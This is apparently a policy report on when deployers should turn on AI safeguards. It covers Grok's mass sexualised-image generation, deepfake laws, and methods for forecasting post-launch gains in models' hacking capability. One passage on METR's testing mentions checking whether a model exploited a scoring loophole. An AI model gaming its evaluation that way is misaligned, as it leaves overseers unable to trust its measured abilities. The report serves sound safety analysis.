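Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In August 2025, xAI gave Grok's video generator a "spicy" mode for suggestive material, and it soon generated topless footage of the singer Taylor Swift for a reporter at The Verge who hadn't asked for nudity. In December, xAI let X users edit pictures by sending a request to Grok's public account.

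Fontana and colleagues explain how Grok differed from earlier tools. Previously, an abuser had to find a tool, obtain and upload a picture of the target, generate the fake in private, and post it somewhere else. With Grok, one public request could replace all four steps, because the target's picture was often already on X and Grok published the result in reply.

Interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to Conger and colleagues. Publicity and an easy tool probably caused this roughly fourteenfold rise, which was too sudden to be explained by better image quality.

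X introduced its first restriction on 8 January, limiting image creation through the Grok account to paying users. Futurism, which dates the change to 9 January, pointed out that paying users could still undress people in images and that the web version of Grok still produced graphic images for free. The paywall did considerably reduce the number of images. Lefkowitz, in an audit of 43 incidents cited by Fontana and colleagues, argues that the paywall earned money from the feature without dealing with the danger.

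Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Within three days, X announced that nobody could use its Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the block on altered images was worldwide, but the block on newly generated ones applied only where such images were illegal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make swimwear images of real people on the morning of 15 January. Conger and colleagues found that Grok also still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and its separate app and website still allowed sexual content.

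Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok during the same weeks, and The Herald (2026) listed investigations, bans and demands for safeguards in several countries. On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

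### How many images?

Estimates of the volume differ partly because researchers counted different things. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) measured how many of Grok's pictures showed people in little clothing. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted images over 24 hours, and her results were published in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, estimated totals. Fontana and colleagues studied a period after X had introduced its restrictions.

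| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | Sample of about 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | 5–6 January | Count of the Grok account's images over 24 hours | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| New York Times | 31 December–8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, with some human checks | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
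| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000, scaled up | About 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | AI screening of 50,041 conversations with images, then human review | About 3% were sexualised images that a user had explicitly requested |

The January estimates are fairly consistent. The New York Times figure is equivalent to about 8,300 images an hour, not far above Oh's count. CCDH's total is higher because it also included men and children and counted swimwear as revealing clothing. CCDH found that 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images were sexualised and applied that share to 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

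The figure for children rests on only 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. The January totals also don't show how many of the people pictured had agreed to the pictures. But in Fontana and colleagues' data, only 57 of 1,526 confirmed requests came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture.

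The 53% in December and the 3% in March can't show how much abuse the restrictions removed, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) allows a fairer comparison. It reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The block X announced around 15 January could not yet have affected most users, so the paywall or some unannounced change probably caused much of the drop.

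Some abuse persisted. Fontana and colleagues found confirmed cases throughout the five weeks they studied, and nine users were responsible for about a fifth of them. Banning the most active accounts might therefore have helped a lot, at least until those users opened new ones. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit pictures were still on the service. Removal was also slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

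Neither investigation had produced a final decision by early December. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Ofcom was now deciding whether X had met its legal duties. Ofcom had dropped the part of the case about age checks after X changed its systems. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

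xAI needed no forecast to anticipate the misuse of Grok, though people often cite the case as a reason to set safeguards by expected capability. DeepNude had shown the misuse six years earlier, and xAI's own video generator had produced fake nudity in August. Once X decided to act, it took about a week to introduce the first restrictions. Better testing before launch, or a rule against undressing real people, would have prevented much of the harm. Such a rule has false positives, such as stopping a swimwear shop from editing its own advertisements, but these do little harm compared with millions of sexualised pictures.

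### Measuring the abuse now

Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, nearly double the count about nine months earlier, and classified 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Its count was the standard figure for years, but it is now outdated because Grok could produce that many sexualised images in a few hours.

A count of published images also misses those that tools return privately, which may be much of what nudify sites produce. TechSpot gives an average of 79 images an hour for the other top sites in Oh's study. Grok's count is about 85 times that of all those sites together, but this may overstate the gap in how many images they produce.

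Traffic is probably the best recent measure of demand. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that ten leading nudify sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over six million of them from the EU. Visits don't measure how many images were made or how many people were victimized, and one person may visit many times. The figure also leaves out general chatbots and programs run at home. Still, it shows that these sites have a very large audience seven years after DeepNude.

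### The laws that followed

The early laws applied to people who shared the images. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to fakes in 2019, but there was no comparable federal crime until the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

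The removal rule addresses a failure found in an earlier audit, summarised by Fontana and colleagues. X removed nothing over three weeks when researchers reported test images as non-consensual nudity, but acted quickly when they reported images for copyright. Fontana and colleagues also cite a study of three forums, in which Cuevas and Ribeiro found that the Act had not suppressed the making of these images. The Act doesn't ban the tools, and it largely doesn't cover someone who makes a fake but never publishes or threatens to publish it.

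Britain went further in dealing with individuals. Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent became an offence in England and Wales in 2024, and creating one or asking someone else to do so became an offence in February 2026. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. Rules on the tools have taken longer. The government announced in December 2025 that it planned to ban nudification tools, and Digital Watch describes the government as legislating against them and bringing AI chatbots under regulation.

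Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned selling, supplying or using AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material (text reproduced in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the ban in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

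Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that general image generators can remain on the market only if they have adequate technical safeguards against the images the ban covers. The law therefore imposes an early policy. Its definition seems narrower than the problem, though, because many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis, and these probably would not all count as showing intimate parts.

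Enforcement has barely started. Nine of the ten leading sites were still online when researchers checked on the day the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU. The European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of these tools, which could matter because the companies control app stores, search results and advertising. A Dutch examination by Offlimits (2025) found no apps made specifically for nude images in Apple's and Google's stores, but Google's search led to lists of nudify websites. Two months later, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found dozens of apps in both stores that could make such images.

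### Harms that did not need better tools

Sexual deepfakes can often do harm even when viewers don't believe them, which matters a great deal for setting safeguards. A schoolgirl whose classmates are passing around a fake nude of her may be humiliated even if everyone knows it is fake. This harm was visible in 2017, when faces still flickered and slipped. A deployer that waited to add safeguards until viewers could no longer tell fakes from real footage would have chosen the wrong capability threshold.

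The number of possible victims, by contrast, did depend on the tools improving, mainly in ease of use. Once a tool needed only one picture, people could use it against almost anyone. A useful test in those years would have measured how many photos and how much time an unskilled person needed to make a recognisable image of a stranger. It could have given a clear warning well before the results were photorealistic.

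Fraud depends much more on quality, because the victim has to believe what they see for long enough to send money. The fake colleagues at Arup would have been useless if their faces had kept visibly glitching. A face swap has to be better still to fool a bank's identity check. Waiting was easier to justify for these harms in 2018, and it would have made sense to prepare a policy in advance and regularly test how realistic the fakes had become.

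Many people also expected deepfakes to disrupt elections much sooner than they did. The US House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on the danger in June 2019, but deepfakes had no clear effect on the 2020 presidential election. By then people had been using the tools for sexual abuse for three years, and that abuse had grown while public debate concentrated on election disruption, which needed much better technology.

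### The tools that did not mature

Voice cloning and face swapping attract attention because both became good enough to do serious damage, so they are poor evidence of how often crude tools improve this much. Suppose that in 2017 people had identified twenty crude tools as future dangers, and only five had become convincing by 2026. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that predictions of rapid improvement were always right, even though they were wrong for the other fifteen. That person would also overlook the users who had put up with unnecessary restrictions on those fifteen.

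The same bias affects estimates of how fast tools improve. People remember a tool that went from needing hundreds of pictures to needing one within six years, and easily overlook one that is still improving slowly. As the election warnings showed, a deployer can correctly forecast that a tool will mature and still not know whether to switch safeguards on this year or in five years.

A fair test would start with a list of tools that people considered crude but dangerous at a fixed date, including tools since forgotten. Researchers could then record what each forecast predicted, and by when, before checking how the tools turned out. Without such a list, researchers can learn from the history of deepfakes how long safeguards took and which ones failed, but they can't estimate how likely the next crude tool is to develop the same way.

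## Estimating how much a model's capability will rise after launch

The histories of voice cloning and face swapping can't tell a deployer how fast its own model will improve. The deployer has to estimate that before launch, for a stated planning period, which is the time one set of safeguards is meant to last before the next review. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Choose the harmful task to track, such as breaking into a small company's network without human help.
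2. Measure how well the model does the task at launch, with strong elicitation.
3. List the changes that the deployer, its users and other software makers will probably make during the planning period.
4. Estimate how much each change would add.
5. State the result as a range.

The task used to measure capability should be close to the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent. A written exam on computer security is easy to run, but a model can pass it without being able to break into a computer system. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test that AISI uses. Narrow tasks each test a single skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which the model has to link many steps into a complete attack. The ranges are more realistic, but AISI had only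 two in May 2026, so it calculated its trends from the narrow tasks.

### Measuring the model at launch

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, elicits a model's ability on software tasks. Testers connect the model to agent software (a scaffold), which gives it tools and lets it act, look at the result and act again. They use a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold that suits the model best and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they run the model on a separate, larger set, so that they don't tune the setup to the tasks they score.

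The model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR's staff then check whether the model had enough compute and whether it exploited a loophole in the scoring. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, so a deployer that retested every month would be testing for much of the year.

Testers also need to switch off the safeguards when testing for misuse, as AISI did in its latest cyber tests. If they count a refusal as a failure, the model's ability will seem to jump on the day someone finds a jailbreak.

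METR and AISI both express their results as a time horizon. They estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which the model succeeds with a given probability. AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model may need much less time than the expert. The success rate is also an average across tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's tasks was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed another third.

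If testing at launch doesn't draw out a model's full ability, the model can later seem to improve without having changed. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks. When testers reran the tasks it had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. Suppose a deployer had recorded only the lower figure, and customers began paying for longer runs six months after launch. The same model would seem to have made about ten months of progress at the study's recent growth rate. Some of the rise may be luck, because the testers retried only the tasks the model had failed.

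AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens each, and acknowledges this understates what models can do. It keeps the limit because a fixed setup makes models comparable over time, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks results would probably improve with more.

A deployer should measure capability with a fixed setup to follow the trend, and with the strongest setup it can run to judge how close the model is to a capability threshold. Comparing the fixed setup's results with the threshold would make the model look safer than it is.

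### Where gains after release come from

Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Developers use many of these techniques before launch, so a good launch test measures the resulting gains. Other gains come after launch, from several sources.

**Prompts and agent software.** A user can get more out of a model by asking it to plan first, or by running it in a scaffold, which is software that can divide a job into parts and check each one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, compared the best models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in a basic scaffold had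 not matched the previous generation's best agent. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark had little room left for improvement.

AISI found that models with search tools could find the DNA sequences for a laboratory design in online databases, even when the instructions did not name them. But the models still struggled to put a whole design together in the right order, so a new tool may remove one obstacle but not the next.

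Users can get more out of a model after launch by using more computing per answer, either letting it work for longer or having it make many attempts and keeping the best. This takes money but no technical skill, and it becomes more common as prices fall. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from extra computing, so a deployer that relies on how much it helped the last model will probably underestimate how much it will help the new one.

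**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller set of examples. It can teach a model to use a tool or make it better at one kind of work. On a hosted service, the deployer decides whether customers can fine-tune the model.

**Silent updates.** A developer can replace a model with an improved version and keep the same name. In spring 2026, AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack with 32 steps. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it completed the attack in three of ten runs. A newer version completed it in six of ten. With so few runs, that difference could be chance. But the newer version also completed AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. A deployer that tests only when the model's name changes would miss such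 a gain.

Users can improve their prompts and agent software without telling the deployer, so the resulting capability gains are harder to detect than gains from updates or fine-tuning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that better scaffolding can call for new safeguards even if the model stays the same.

### Gains expressed as training compute

A prompt that helps with arithmetic is hard to compare to a tool that helps with research. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement.

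Suppose a model scores 50% on a test, and a model trained with ten times as much computing power scores 60%. If a better prompt raises the first model's score to 60%, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. In general, let f(C) be the score of a model trained with computing power C. If an enhancement raises that model's score to s, the enhancement's gain is C*/C, where f(C*) = s.

Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results for five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Most of the enhancements improved a model more than five times the training compute would have, and some more than twenty times the compute would have. They were also cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1% as much as the original training.

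These numbers are useful as history, but a deployer shouldn't apply them to today's models, because they come from 2023 models and developers now build in many of the same techniques before launch. The size of a gain measured in training compute also depends on the test. If scores barely rise with compute, even a modest improvement from a prompt will look like an enormous gain. Two enhancements that are each worth a factor of five may not be worth twenty-five together, because both may fix the same mistakes.

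### How fast successive models improve

Researchers have rarely measured the same model's capability before and after release, so most evidence on growth comes from comparing new models with earlier ones. This is the right comparison for a deployer that expects to offer a stronger successor through the same product.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the 50% horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months in METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. Growth later sped up. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

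AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks changed even faster, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not say whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

| Source | Tasks | Models compared | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software, 50% success | 2019–2025 | About 7 months |
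| AISI, from METR's data | Software, 80% success | Since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Hacking, 50% success | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Hacking, 50% success | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | Cyber, 80% success | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |

The recent figures are close together, considering that different groups used different tasks. Over a one-year planning period, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

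The estimates have held up fairly well to checking. AISI's figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

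That uncertainty affects any forecast of when a model will cross a threshold. Even if a deployer knows the growth rate well, say that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an estimate of the starting level that is off by a factor of 2.3 shifts the predicted date by more than five months.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person two to thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend measured while models were moving through the two-to-thirty-minute range will exaggerate how fast they were improving.

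The tests are also running out of hard tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Deployers shouldn't assume that harms that depend on good judgement will arrive on the same schedule as harms that depend on writing code.

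AISI's newest range shows how quickly models can start solving the harder tests. The range, "Zero Energy", simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

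### From 27% to 76% in three months

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a contestant breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on these exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

A straight-line forecast adds the same number of points each month. The score had risen 49 points in three months, or about 16 a month, so the forecast passes 100%, the maximum possible score, around the new year and reaches 125% in February.

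In an S-shaped forecast, scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a ceiling and only the hardest challenges are left. The usual version, the logistic curve, multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor in each period. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so GPT-5's were 27/73, or 0.37, and its successor's were 76/24, or 3.17. The odds therefore grew by a factor of about 8.6 in three months. The same growth over the next three months would give odds of about 27 to 1, or a score of 96%.

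This assumes a perfect score is possible. If a fifth of the challenges were broken or unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 80%, and a curve through the same two results would already be almost flat.

| Forecast from the two results | December 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 92% | 125% | 174% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 87% | 96% | over 99% |
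| S-curve with a ceiling of 80% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

All three curves pass exactly through both results, so two results aren't enough to tell which curve is right. More data is of limited help. METR avoids fitting S-curves to its time horizons because the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

The S-curves are also easy to misread. They predict that the score will level off, as any score out of 100 must, but the ability to hack can keep growing after that. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested two later OpenAI models on isolated challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol could not, but someone looking only at those scores would have concluded that little had changed. Once a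 model scores above about 80%, a harder test is more useful to a deployer than a better curve.

The 49 points also compare two different models, so they don't measure how much GPT-5 itself improved after August. To measure that, testers would have needed to rerun GPT-5 in November with the best agent software and budget then available. If it had scored 40%, for example, GPT-5's users could have gained 13 of the 49 points without a new model, and the other 36 would have come from its successor.

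Some of the improvement may have come from models running for longer. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin attributed the growing danger to models' ability to work for extended periods. OpenAI began planning as though each new model might reach its "High" level of cyber risk, but did not publish a date by which it expected one to do so.

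### Turning the estimates into a range

Suppose a deployer launches a model that has a two-hour time horizon on network attacks when tested with the strongest elicitation the deployer can manage. The deployer plans to review its safeguards in six months and expects three changes. These numbers are invented.

| Expected change | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better agent software | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
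| Users pay for more computing | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Updates to the model | No gain | 1.6 times |
| All three together | 1.4 times | 6 times |

After six months, the horizon would be between about three and twelve hours. The range is wide partly because multiplying the high estimates assumes that everything goes well for the attacker at once. It also assumes that the gains are independent. Better agent software might reduce the gain from a larger budget by wasting fewer tokens, or increase it by keeping the model working usefully for longer.

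The deployer can narrow the range by measuring some of the gains before launch. It can test the model with both ten times the usual budget and the best outside agent software. It then has to forecast only the gains from software that nobody has written yet and from updates it hasn't finished. If it includes the measured gains in its launch measurement, it must remove them from the list of expected gains to avoid counting them twice.

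If the deployer expects to switch to a new model within the six months, it should use the trend across models to make a separate estimate. Six months of growth is about 2.4-fold if the doubling time is 4.7 months, and about 1.7-fold if it is eight months. After what happened in spring 2026, the top of the range should be well above both. How much room to leave below a threshold is a separate decision that depends on both the harm and the forecast.

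### How accurate past forecasts were

Few forecasts of dangerous capabilities are precise enough to check. In cybersecurity, most of those from the past year underestimated the pace of progress. Anyone who had extended AISI's November 2025 trend would have underestimated capabilities within months, though AISI had described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time and warned against reading its trends as forecasts. AISI also spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin).

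Anthropic made a similar mistake about how soon its competitors would catch up. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Within weeks, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios.

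*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast about software tasks that also looks too slow. The median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Early in the year, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. One more doubling would reach the median, and most of the year was still left. The post warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because METR had few tasks that long.

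In 2025, however, progress was slower than some prominent forecasts had predicted. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very rapid progress that year reasonably compelling, and thought it might bring an 8-hour horizon on METR's tasks by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, implied a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, which is about half of the predicted gain.

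These errors look smaller when expressed as time. On a revised set of tasks, Opus 4.6 passed the 8-hour mark about six months after the date Greenblatt had considered. That is still a long time for users to put up with unnecessary restrictions, as they would have if a deployer had relied on the faster forecast.

Very short-term forecasts have a better record, at least when the forecaster knows what is being developed. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models might soon reach its "High" level for biological risk, and it gave ChatGPT Agent that rating in July. It made a similar warning about cybersecurity in December 2025 and later rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" in that category. But OpenAI was predicting its own ratings of models it was already developing, which is much easier than predicting what a competitor will have in a year.

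This record is too small to give a reliable error rate, and it is probably biased because people are more likely to write about forecasts that failed badly. But it suggests that deployers should allow for forecasts that predict too much progress as well as too little. The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 missed in opposite directions, so anyone who raised or lowered their estimates after one miss could easily have been wrong the next time.

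### From a test score to real uplift

Even a perfect forecast of a model's benchmark score would not show how much the model helps a criminal, because test tasks are usually tidier than real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. The same could happen with harmful tasks, so a deployer can't assume that a model with a high test score could carry out a real attack.

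A model can also score higher on a benchmark because the material is familiar. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The higher score still matters because attackers often use old flaws that companies haven't fixed, but it is a poor guide to how the model would do against a company that keeps its software up to date.

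Capability gains are also hard to estimate because an attack needs several skills, and the weakest can limit the whole attack. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at avoiding detection, up from 51%. The improvement would help an intruder a lot against an unmonitored company, but much less against one with good monitoring. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though it still considered the model a meaningful risk to real systems.

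The most direct way to measure uplift is to give people a task and compare those who have the model with those who don't. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The practical effect depends on how many people succeed without AI. The same increase in odds would raise a 20% success rate to about 54%, but a 2% rate to only about 9%. Writing a feasible plan is also easier than carrying it out, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

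Such studies can also compare an old model with a new one, which is closer to what a deployer needs to plan for a successor. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task was harmless, but the same design would work with a safe stand-in for a dangerous task.

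Human studies are slow and expensive, and a new model may replace the one under test before the results are ready. The comparison group also changes as open-weight models catch up. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. The uplift from a deployer's own model can therefore shrink even while its test scores rise.

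## Comparing the costs of early, prepared and reactive safeguards

A deployer needs more than an accurate forecast to decide when to switch safeguards on. If it sees a 30% chance of dangerous capability this year, it still has to compare the harm of being unprotected with the cost of safeguards that will probably be unnecessary. Economists and scholars of technology studied this kind of problem long before chatbots existed, mostly for forests, pollution and industrial technology.

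### Control is easiest when least is known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a new technology is easy to change at first, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, one reason this knowledge comes late is that many effects appear only after people have turned the technology into products and used them on a large scale.

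Collingridge's dilemma contains a reason not to act early as well as a reason to do so, though people often cite it for the latter. His own remedies were mostly ways to keep mistakes correctable. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping options open, making a technology less sensitive to errors, and managing how entrenched it becomes. They add that experience of similar decisions can help to avoid big mistakes before anyone understands the new technology. For example, xAI could have learned from DeepNude before it let users edit pictures with Grok. Collingridge's remedies come closest to a prepared policy, in which the deployer pays to be able to act quickly later.

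The dilemma is weaker for a hosted AI service than for a motorway or a power station, because the deployer can change a filter in a day. But customers come to depend on how a service works, and Speechify had to shorten its usual notice period to add its consent check quickly.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced a way to account for irreversible harm. They considered a natural area that its owner could develop now or later but could not restore afterwards.

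Suppose that clearing a forest for farming is worth 100, to use invented numbers. Keeping it is worth 180 if its plants turn out to be medically useful and nothing if they don't, with equal chances. Keeping it is worth 90 on average, so an owner who must make a permanent decision today should clear it. But if the owner can learn from a study within a year whether the plants are useful, and clearing a year late is worth 90, waiting is better. The owner can then keep the forest if the plants are useful, for 180, or clear it if they aren't, for 90. That averages 135, which is 35 more than clearing today. Economists call this gain the quasi-option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the increase in expected benefits from waiting.

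Waiting in this example means keeping the forest, because the owner can still clear it later. For an AI system, restricting a risky feature usually keeps the most options open. A deployer can loosen a filter next month, but it can't take back a fake nude that is already circulating at a school. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore supports stricter safeguards while the deployer is still learning, although "waiting" would ordinarily suggest holding off on them.

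The argument has limits. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defends Arrow and Fisher by pointing out that they accepted an irreversible action can still be right if its benefits are large enough. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) found that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

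Safeguards also cause losses that nobody can recover. In discussing climate change, the OECD compares irreversible warming with the money spent on cutting emissions, which can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild. Engineers who build an unnecessary filter can't recover the months they spent on it. Sunstein (2008) observed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only one way. A vaccine researcher whose questions a chatbot refuses for half a year can't get that time back. So besides whether a harm is irreversible, it matters how large it is and whether anyone can make up for it.

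*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes that regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. This describes the prepared policy well. The cost of building the safeguard is the price of the option, and the deployer uses the option only if the trigger is met.

### What safeguards built too soon can get wrong

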